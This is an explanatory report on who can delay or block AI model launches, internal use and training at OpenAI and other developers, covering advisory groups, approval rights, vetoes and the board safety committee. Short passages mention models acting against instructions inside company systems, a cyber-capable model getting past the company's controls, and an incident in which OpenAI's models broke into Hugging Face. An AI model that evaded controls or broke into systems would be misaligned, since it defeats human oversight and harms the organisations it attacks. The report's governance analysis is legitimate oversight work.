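# The power of safety teams to delay or block AI model launches

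## How a model reaches release and who can stop it

Companies that build large AI models conduct a safety review of each new model before deciding whether to release it. Their staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they work out what safeguards it needs. A launch means making the model available outside the company, whether to a few customers or to everyone. Some developers say that their safety staff or a board committee can delay or stop a launch.

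How much a safety team can prevent depends a good deal on when it first reviews the model. Developers work on a model for months before any customer sees it, and the company's employees may use it for much of that time. A reviewer who first looks at the model a week before launch can still block its release, but had no say over what it did inside the company before then.

### From training to general release

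Picture an invented company, Brackwater, which begins to train a new model in January and means to sell it from June.

Brackwater's engineers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text. Then they tune it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing well on set tasks. Someone could already stop the model at this stage by refusing to let a training run begin or continue. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. Ideally the documentation would amount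 to a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI presents this as a goal to build towards and concedes that nobody can yet make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

As training nears its end, Brackwater's testers try to find out how dangerous the model is at its worst. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for catastrophic risks, describes how one developer did this as of April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a new version was on the way. Under the 2025 rules, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They start with automated tests, and if reviewers want more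 evidence, experts do slower work, such as trying to provoke the model into giving harmful help or running studies in a biology laboratory. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to get work out of a model after its release.

The testers measure the model against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer sets in advance and that trigger required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies such thresholds in nine developers' policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help towards creating a known biological or chemical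 threat than the tools of 2021 could. Certain scores on OpenAI's automated tests suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, but people have to judge whether it has. Much of the reviewers' influence lies in this judgement, well before anyone discusses blocking a launch, because a model they place below the threshold needs no new safeguards under these rules.

According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI now regards perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for thresholds when combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is more general and easier to measure than the danger posed by a novice with a laboratory, but it is less directly related to any particular harm.

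A safeguard is any measure that lowers a model's risk. Brackwater might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, monitor what users do with it, or offer it only to customers whose identity the company has checked.

In April, while the tests are still running, Brackwater's programmers start to write code with the model. This is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model before it launches, or even if it never does. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is already doing useful work. Employees often get a model with fewer safeguards than the one customers will get. Kwon and Casper mention "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permissions no outside customer would have, such as reading the company's private code or starting new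 training runs. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI, adds that staff there can connect a model to the wider internet, the office messaging system and internal infrastructure, and that doing so raises the risk.

It is less clear who could block a model's internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) said that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, but stressed how little outsiders knew about it. The paper proposed that each company set up a board to supervise such deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) does treat internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with close monitoring and tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

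Internal use before release matters more as it gets longer. Stix and colleagues expected developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and to keep some of them internal for as long as they were in use. By November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were telling the news site Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

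In May, Brackwater opens the model to forty business customers. This limited release counts as a launch, even if the public doesn't hear about it. It can also serve as a safeguard. OpenAI lists gradually expanding access, while monitoring for abuse at each step, among the measures that can support a claim of safety. The reviewers also get another chance to object each time access expands.

General release in June is Brackwater's last easy chance to block the model. Afterwards, it could still take the model off its servers, but this would anger customers. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it could not get the copies back. Reviewers may also assess a model again after release. OpenAI's rules call for a new assessment when the company significantly changes the terms of use, for example by publishing weights or letting customers train the model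 further, if the earlier reports no longer apply.

Brackwater publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, with the model. The developer writes this report and chooses what to leave out. OpenAI, for instance, commits to publishing its reasoning for a deployment decision but reserves the right to redact or summarise it.

### The people who test, advise and decide

The people who test a model usually have the least authority over its launch, even though they know the model best. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that a preparedness team forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, research teams worked on safety and alignment, and platform safety teams wrote the usage policies and watched for misuse after release. These teams supply evidence for the launch decision. At OpenAI, the results of automated tests go into a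 Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report describes how the company plans to contain the risk, how well each measure works and how much risk remains.

A separate group weighs that evidence. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, then makes a recommendation that the decision-maker may accept or reject. It also decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear, which matters because nobody has an occasion to object to a launch that isn't reviewed.

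Executives then decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes this decision. At most companies, the board of directors oversees management but doesn't handle individual products. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to oversee these decisions, and the 2025 framework allows the board to reverse them.

Not every developer has a body at each of these levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published rules on criteria that included whether a management risk committee meets regularly and whether the company has defined how it makes go/no-go decisions. It gave one framework 0% for the committee and 75% for the decision procedure. That framework leaves the final decision to "the Executive Officers (or their delegates)", who must also check that the recommendation they receive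 is based on a good-faith effort to find out what the model can do. A company can thus define who decides without having a standing committee of managers to argue the other side.

### Four outcomes of a review

If Brackwater's tests put the model over its biological threshold, the review group might still approve the June launch if it finds that the existing filters keep the risk low enough. It might also approve the June launch on the condition that Brackwater first blocks detailed laboratory advice for everyone except verified research institutes. If the test results are inconclusive, the group can delay the launch and ask for another month of tests. It can also refuse the launch because none of the company's safeguards would reduce the risk enough.

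These outcomes overlap. If the new block takes eight weeks to build, the conditional approval delays the launch just as a demand for more tests would. If nobody knows how to build it, the condition amounts to a refusal. Customers who see no product by the end of June cannot tell which of these happened, or whether a chip shortage caused the delay.

Under OpenAI's written rules, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different terms of release. The options do not include a flat "do not launch". The SAG could presumably get the same result by asking for safeguards that the company cannot yet provide, but it would have to phrase its objection as a request for changes, and under the framework it should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

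*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the protocols for release decisions as determining whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available. Two of those three questions are about how to launch rather than whether to. The same paper notes that guidance on turning risk analyses into safety cases remains underdeveloped. This leaves much to a review group's judgement, which an impatient executive can readily dispute.

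A refusal also needs somebody to respect it. If Brackwater's review group only advises, the chief executive can hear its refusal and launch anyway.

### Stopping a launch, internal use or training

Suppose the chief executive accepts the refusal and withdraws the model from the forty trial customers. The refusal has stopped the launch, and by July no outsider can use the model. But Brackwater's programmers still work with it every day, and its researchers have begun using it to build a successor.

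Withholding a model from release is enough to prevent some dangers. For example, an outsider can't get help with a pathogen from a model that only the company's staff can use. But an employee could still misuse the model, or the model could act against its instructions while it has access to the company's systems. According to Exame, Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate its risks. Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects everything the company later sells, because a model that speeds up AI research shapes the models that follow it.

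OpenAI's capability thresholds trigger different restrictions for different dangers. A model that reaches the "High" level in biology needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A model that reaches "High" in cybersecurity needs those safeguards and, before large-scale internal deployment, safeguards against its own misbehaviour, since a model good at breaking into computers might get past the company's controls. The next level is "Critical", which in cybersecurity includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

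Stopping training is the most drastic of these measures for the developer because it delays future products as well as the current one. A developer can still do it quickly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off model output in its research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Deciding to give the order is harder. A company may also pause one run while others continue.

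Objections to internal use are harder to time than objections to a launch, which has a known date. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems change continuously, as engineers retrain them and connect them to other tools, without the natural checkpoints of a product release. Brackwater's programmers may have started with a trial on a few files in April and given the model access to most of the company by July. Unless the company has set a checkpoint in advance, a reviewer would struggle to know when to object.

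### Right, use and evidence

Assessing a claim that a safety team can stop a model requires knowing who can block a launch and whether anyone can overrule them. It also requires knowing whether they use that power when the launch date is close and the company wants the sale, and how anyone outside the company would know. The last question may be the hardest to answer, because OpenAI's promise to publish test results covers major deployments, and a model that reviewers blocked may never get a system card.

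## Formal sign-off at the main developers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's management on launches but cannot stop one by itself. Management makes the decision and doesn't have to wait for the group's advice. The other large developers also mostly leave the final decision to senior leaders, but some share it with a safety officer or require a governance body to agree first.

### Recommendation, approval right, veto and override

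Suppose that Brackwater's review group tells the chief executive in a memo that the model's filters are too weak for the June launch. If the group can only make recommendations, she can launch the model anyway without breaking any rule.

An approval right means that a launch may not proceed until a named person or body agrees. A group with this right can delay a launch past its planned date by doing nothing.

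A veto is a refusal that stops a launch unless someone has the power to override it. Anyone with an approval right can also veto a launch by refusing to approve it. A group could hold a veto without an approval right, but it would then have to object before the launch, which would go ahead if the group did nothing.

An override is a decision by a higher authority to launch despite a reviewer's refusal or objection. If Brackwater's chief executive can override the group herself, its veto does little more than make her formally responsible for the decision. If only the board can override it, she has to persuade directors who might otherwise never have heard about the problem.

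Companies' descriptions of their own procedures can blur these differences. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the SAG can recommend a launch but cannot approve one. OpenAI's post announcing the 2025 version of the framework, however, described the SAG's recommendations as "ranging from approving deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections", and its update on voluntary commitments introduced the group as a way to provide "structured oversight and decision making". A reader of either could reasonably conclude that the SAG signs off on launches.

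The main questions about any sign-off rule are who must be asked before a launch, who decides, who can override the decision, and what happens if nobody decides. The last question distinguishes an approval right, which holds the launch until someone approves it, from a veto, which lets the launch proceed unless someone blocks it.

### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI applies its 2025 framework only to new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and whose risks aren't already addressed by an existing Safeguards Report, so the SAG doesn't have to review every release. These deployments include every frontier model the company plans to release externally. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments may need few new ones and little new testing.

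Consulting the SAG is the normal procedure for a model within that scope, but an appendix to the framework weakens the requirement considerably. Management "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", and the group cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by keeping the discussion going. If the SAG asks for another month of tests, management has to agree before the launch is delayed.

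Management, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, also decides whether to accept any risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. But the framework requires a model that reaches the High threshold to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. If the SAG finds that the safeguards fall short and management agrees, launching the model unchanged would break the company's own rule. Management can, however, decide that the SAG is mistaken and the safeguards are sufficient, and its decision is final. To establish that OpenAI had broken the rule, an outsider would have to show on technical grounds that the safeguards were inadequate, probably without seeing all of the evidence.

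The board can reverse a decision or require a different course of action, so it could cancel a launch that management had approved or order one that management had refused. The framework doesn't give the SAG a right of appeal to the board, although any employee can report a suspected violation under a separate policy on raising concerns.

Management can go ahead with a launch if the SAG never reaches a view. The framework doesn't cover what happens if management never decides, but the launch would presumably wait, since the decision to go ahead is management's. In the terms defined above, the SAG makes recommendations, management holds an approval right, and the board can veto a launch or override a refusal.

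The SAG has firmer powers earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a particular capability could lead to severe harm and from which OpenAI derives its thresholds. It also has a say over which unclear cases the framework covers. Together, these powers could affect more launches than a veto would, because they help settle what counts as dangerous before anyone has a product to defend. But both powers depend on the framework, and management decides whether to change it after the SAG reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation.

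Management also appoints the SAG's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, a role that is meant to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the SAG could recommend a launch that every member except the chair opposed. Management could decline to reappoint a member who objected too often, and the framework doesn't protect members against this.

OpenAI undertakes to document the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they can find out if an executive rejects the group's advice. This could deter executives from overruling the group, because the company's researchers can easily get jobs elsewhere, but only if someone asks for the summary.

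### What changed after 2023

OpenAI's (2023) *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published that December, set out the same chain of decision as the 2025 framework. The chief executive made decisions by default, and the board could reverse them. The beta also contained the same sentence about filibusters. A preparedness team did the technical work and sent regular reports to the SAG.

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework differed in setting a fixed limit on risk. OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, before and after safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and could develop one further only if those scores were all high or lower. No reviewer had a veto, but the limit ruled out some launches whatever management thought of them. If OpenAI had published a score of "high"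 after safeguards and launched the model anyway, anyone could have seen that it had broken its own rule.

The limit was weaker than it appeared, however, because management approved the scores that were supposed to bind it. Changes to the scorecard followed the same procedure as other decisions. The SAG assessed the case, its chair passed it on with suggested next steps, and management made the final decision.

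In 2025, OpenAI replaced the ceiling with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It called the earlier practice of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and said it would assess each safeguard more thoroughly instead. This technical criticism is fair, because a low score could mislead. A model might refuse every question in a test and still answer a user who phrased the same question more cleverly. But the change also replaced a limit that outsiders could check with a judgement that they mostly can't.

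Some smaller changes reduced what the board hears without asking. Under the beta, the preparedness team sent a monthly report to the SAG, management and the board. The SAG's chair shared each case with the board when passing it to management, and management consulted the board on the SAG's membership. The 2025 version omits all three provisions, but gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports. The beta also described pausing deployment or development as a last resort that might be necessary. The 2025 version omits this remark and keeps the preference for targeted, non-disruptive recommendations, but it does require a halt to development in some cases at the Critical level.

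In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI announced that a model now needs a safety review before it advances from one stage to the next, including from research to internal deployment. These earlier reviews partly fix the problem of reviewers who first see a model shortly before its launch. However, OpenAI wrote only that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee.

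One can read that "may" in two ways. The 2025 framework already sends covered launches to the SAG, so the post might mean only that the group needn't also examine every routine step inside the company. Or it might mean that less senior staff now make many of the determinations and bring in the SAG when they see fit. The rule also requires only that a review take place before the company moves on, which is weaker than requiring the reviewers to agree.

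On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework more thoroughly. Constantin reported that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, attributed the urgency to the incident in which its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that the company had put in place requirements for safe development that "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Her remark was about how OpenAI would develop models and did not address whether the rewrite will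 change who approves their release.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 18 November 2026. In late September, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to its new safety documentation for training runs. That framework may be the new version or a separate document. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is not a substitute for the new version, because it matches OpenAI's practices to new laws and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

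Unless OpenAI has changed its sign-off procedure privately, it is deciding on its most dangerous models under rules it wrote before it had any like them. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before any model got there. On 1 September 2026, it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November the company gave selected security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding software flaws and working out how to attack them, and rated that model Critical too. OpenAI had said only that it "expected" to update the framework first, so it didn't break a promise.

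### The other developers

Published safety policies commonly cover accountability, which METR describes as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms", but METR warns that each policy takes its own approach. Companies revise these policies often. The rules below come from versions published in 2024 and 2025, and later versions may have moved sign-off to someone else.

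Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its second version, which took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and this officer together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards were adequate and whether to deploy it. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that selects some of its directors. Neither had to consent to the launch. The board did have to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, whereas OpenAI's management can approve changes to its framework.

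The officer's power depends on what "together" means. If both had to agree, the officer could veto a launch, which no one on OpenAI's SAG can do. If the chief executive's view prevailed in a disagreement, the officer was only an adviser. The policy didn't specify how to resolve such a dispute. Anthropic replaced this version in 2026 with a third, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause, so the same arrangement may no longer apply.

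Google DeepMind came closer to a true approval right. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 required developers to write a safety case for any model that reached a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold. The model could go to general release only after the appropriate corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate, so it stayed unreleased if that body made no decision. The framework named several internal councils that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability, but it didn't specify which of them would handle a given release or whether more senior executives could overrule the finding.

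Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gave the deployment decision to the executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Staff sent them test results and a reasoned recommendation to deploy. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, let a leadership team ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. At both companies, a senior manager had to approve a launch, and the specialists who had examined the model could only advise.

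xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied more on numbers. It set limits for results on particular tests, such as how often a model may answer dangerous requests, and made individual employees responsible for particular risks. It was much less clear about who signs off on a launch. A numerical limit can restrain a company without any reviewer having a veto, as OpenAI's old ceiling did, but somebody still has to choose the test and accept the result.

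| Developer and version | Who must be asked | Who decides | Who can override | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The SAG, though management can proceed without it | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | The launch presumably waits for management, but not for the SAG |
| Anthropic, version 2 (since replaced) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | Not specified; the board and the trust are told before deployment | The launch waits |
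| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A corporate governance body, if the model reaches a critical capability level | The same body, on whether the safety case is adequate | Not specified | General release waits |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | The same officers | Not specified | The launch waits |
| Meta, February 2025 | A leadership team | The same team | Not specified | The launch waits |
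| xAI, August 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Not specified | Unclear |

Where a policy's override rule is "Not specified", the chief executive can probably still override the decision. In an ordinary company, the chief executive can overrule a committee of subordinates, or replace its members, unless a rule prevents it.

### Formal and real authority

This section has so far described what people are entitled to do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Someone who depends on others for information can have formal authority without real authority.

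In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick one at random. Each can put effort into finding out. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

If the superior finds out, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she knows nothing better and would otherwise have no project at all. Their interests overlap to a degree α, between 0 and 1, so on average his choice is worth αB to her. If neither finds out, nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort, the superior can expect

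E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The first term covers cases she decides herself, and the second covers cases in which she signs what her subordinate put in front of her. Suppose she is busy and learns enough to judge for herself only 10% of the time, while he does so 80% of the time. She then makes the real choice in 10% of cases and he makes it in 72% (0.9 × 0.8), although she has the formal right to decide in all of them.

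On this view, OpenAI's SAG could be more powerful than its rules suggest. A chief executive is unlikely to read hundreds of pages of test results on every model. If he usually follows the SAG's recommendation because he has no independent view, the group has real authority over those launches even though it has no veto. But he has the most reason to form his own view when a delay would be expensive, and other executives will be keen to help him, so the SAG's influence would be weakest on the most valuable launches. If he informs himself 70% of the time instead of 10%, the share of launches over which the group has real authority falls from 72% to 24%, even if its members work just as hard. Aghion and Tirole would expect them to work less hard, because their effort would matter less often.

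OpenAI's management appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so it can choose advisers who broadly share its aims. This may well make management more willing to trust and follow the group's advice, but it also makes the group less likely to give advice that management would strongly oppose.

A reviewer with much stronger formal powers may still have too little time to use them well. Suppose the head of safety at Brackwater, a hypothetical developer, can veto a launch, and not even the chief executive can override her. If she receives 300 pages of test results at 5 p.m. on 31 May and the launch is at 9 a.m. the next day, she has 16 hours to review them and decide.

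Suppose the person who must sign off on a launch can't check the results overnight, so she relies on a two-page summary by the team that wants to launch. If the summary omits a worrying experiment, she won't know to ask about it. To veto anyway, she would have to tell forty customers and an angry chief executive that she had stopped the launch without finding anything wrong. Most people in her position would probably let it go ahead, so the launch team has most of the real authority even though she has the formal authority.

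The superior in the theoretical model gains nothing by refusing every project, but refusing is the safety reviewer's job, and she may reasonably think that a month's delay does less harm than a catastrophe. An approval right would serve her better than a veto because she could hold the launch until she had finished reading, whereas a veto would require her to find grounds for an objection by the nine o'clock deadline.

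If the person who must sign off on a launch declines to do so overnight, the launch team will probably send her the next results earlier. Her formal right to decide can therefore get her the information she needs to use it well. Aghion and Tirole argued that who holds the right to decide affects who bothers to learn what. But if she signs overnight, the team learns that it can give her just one evening to review the results.

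A reviewer given more time would still see only the tests that somebody chose to run, so she would also need the power to order new ones and to consult people outside the launch team. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has some of this power. It can recommend deeper investigation of a model's abilities and seek independent expert opinion on the evidence. But the 2025 framework sets no minimum time between the group receiving the reports and management deciding, and management doesn't have to wait for the extra work to finish.

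## The OpenAI board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a launch that the company's management has approved. The SSC is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Two state governments have put its power to halt releases in writing, making it the best-documented power of this kind at any large developer. The SSC's chair has testified that the committee has delayed models, but the public doesn't know when or why.

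### From advisory panel to independent committee

The board set up the committee on 28 May 2024, when OpenAI had just begun to train its next frontier model. OpenAI (2024) announced that day that board chair Bret Taylor would lead it, alongside the directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, who is also the chief executive. Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness and security. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company whose safety they were assessing, and Altman made management's final decision on launches. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

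The committee's first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes, after which the board changed the committee. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman and the five employees were no longer listed. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

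A drawback of removing the employees was that people who knew the models well would now brief the members instead of deliberating with them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee gained formal authority, but its members would have to work harder to get the information that could give them real authority.

It was also unclear whether the committee could act alone. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman, so he would have a vote if the committee needed the board's agreement to delay a model. The board defined the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, but OpenAI hasn't published that document.

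### What the attorneys general negotiated

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a corporation that could raise money more easily, and its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had a say because the parent organisation is a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in his state.

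After reviews lasting a year or more, each agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Department of Justice, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), presented these commitments as concessions won in "extensive negotiations" to ensure, among other things, that OpenAI would prioritise safety.

OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission as well as serve its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

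The SSC stayed with the Foundation, so it needed some direct authority over Group, the separate company that builds and sells the models. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) required the Foundation and Group to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over Group's actions on safety and security.

An ordinary approval right would hold every launch until the committee agreed. The word "effective" may mean that the committee gets the same result without a formal vote, for example because Group won't launch a model while the committee has concerns. In that case, a launch might go ahead if the committee did nothing, as it would under a veto. The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", but only people who know that practice can tell how the right works.

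The committee can require extra safeguards or stop a release altogether, even for a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would let through. Suppose Brackwater had such a committee. If its new model fell well below the biological threshold but testers found that it deepened the delusions of distressed users, the committee could hold the model back even though no threshold applied. It could also reject management's judgement that the model was below a threshold. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effects of chatbots on mental health.

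Another commitment bars Group's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, including the committee's decisions. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, called this a "critical foundational requirement". A director who opposed a halt couldn't properly object that it would cost the company a billion dollars in sales. But he could argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful competitor get ahead, and a director privately worried about sales would have every reason to make that argument.

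The memorandum doesn't name anyone who can override the committee. Group's managers presumably can't, if the contract works as described. The Foundation's board might be able to, because it created the committee and could try to change the committee's members or powers. The board must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't expressly require his consent. He could take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco.

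Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their wording supports him, since the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release. But OpenAI had now made that commitment to officials outside the company, who could hold OpenAI to it.

### Kolter's interview and his testimony

In the same interview, published in November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He would say only that it could do things like "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

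He was more forthcoming in court six months later. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued over the company's turn towards profit, and *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in a federal court in California in 2026. The verdict was that Musk had sued too late.

On 12 May 2026, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). He added that the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. Not For Private Gain also reports him as saying that the committee had met no pushback when it exercised its authority.

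Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee has delayed some models, because he was under oath and Musk's lawyers had every reason to look for flaws in his account. But he also had a reason to present the committee favorably, since OpenAI was defending itself against the claim that it had strayed from its mission. His testimony doesn't contradict the earlier interview, in which he refused to answer the question. The formal requests may have come before or after that interview.

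The testimony is less clear about how strong the committee is. A delay could have lasted three days or three months. Kolter also spoke of requests, and if management agreed to both, nobody yet knows what happens when it refuses. Management may have agreed because it respects the committee's authority, or because the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept. If the committee had held back a valuable model for months while the chief executive argued for release, that would be much stronger evidence of its power.

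When the committee's requests for data delayed a model, the launch was probably waiting for the committee's final review. This suggests that the "effective approval right" works much like an ordinary approval right, at least for those models. It also suggests that members can get better evidence by making a launch wait.

### Staff, overlapping boards and an unpublished contract

Not For Private Gain accepts that the committee can halt releases and, because of Kolter's testimony, rates OpenAI "compliant" on that commitment. It doubts that the committee has the time, help and independence to use the power well. The report's signatories are critics of OpenAI who work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. OpenAI served one of them, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena at his home during the Musk case. But he had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously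 optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had. The committee's members are part-time directors. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but, as far as the coalition could tell, nobody to help oversee Group. What OpenAI has said about the committee's support dates mostly from 2024, when it wrote that members would receive regular technical reports on current and future models and meet representatives of the safety and security teams. This could give them plenty of information, but it would come from employees of the company that wants to launch the model, and the committee would struggle to check it without analysts of its own.

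The Foundation could demand such analysts. Under the memorandum with the California Department of Justice, Group must provide, free of charge, the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, so the Foundation would be partly responsible for any shortage of staff.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it didn't, described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain describes this as a worrying gap between OpenAI's commitments and how its leaders think of the nonprofit. However, the question was about research, so his answer is weak evidence of what help the committee gets with oversight.

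The coalition's complaint about overlapping boards is stronger. When the coalition wrote its report, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap helps "avoid fragmented governance" and ensures that the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who sit on both boards learn a good deal about the business, but they evidently don't need a vote on both to stay informed, since Kolter attends Group's board meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get.

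Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The rule about considering only the mission is supposed to keep sales out of their safety decisions, but no outsider can check what a director considered. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY would join both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer, which could give them a conflict of interest.

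The public also can't read the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish what OpenAI counts as a matter of "safety and security" or whether the contract is still in force. It also asked whether the committee's rights would survive the stock-market listing OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The secrecy matters less because OpenAI must promptly give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments, so he can check whether OpenAI is keeping to it, though employees and reporters can't.

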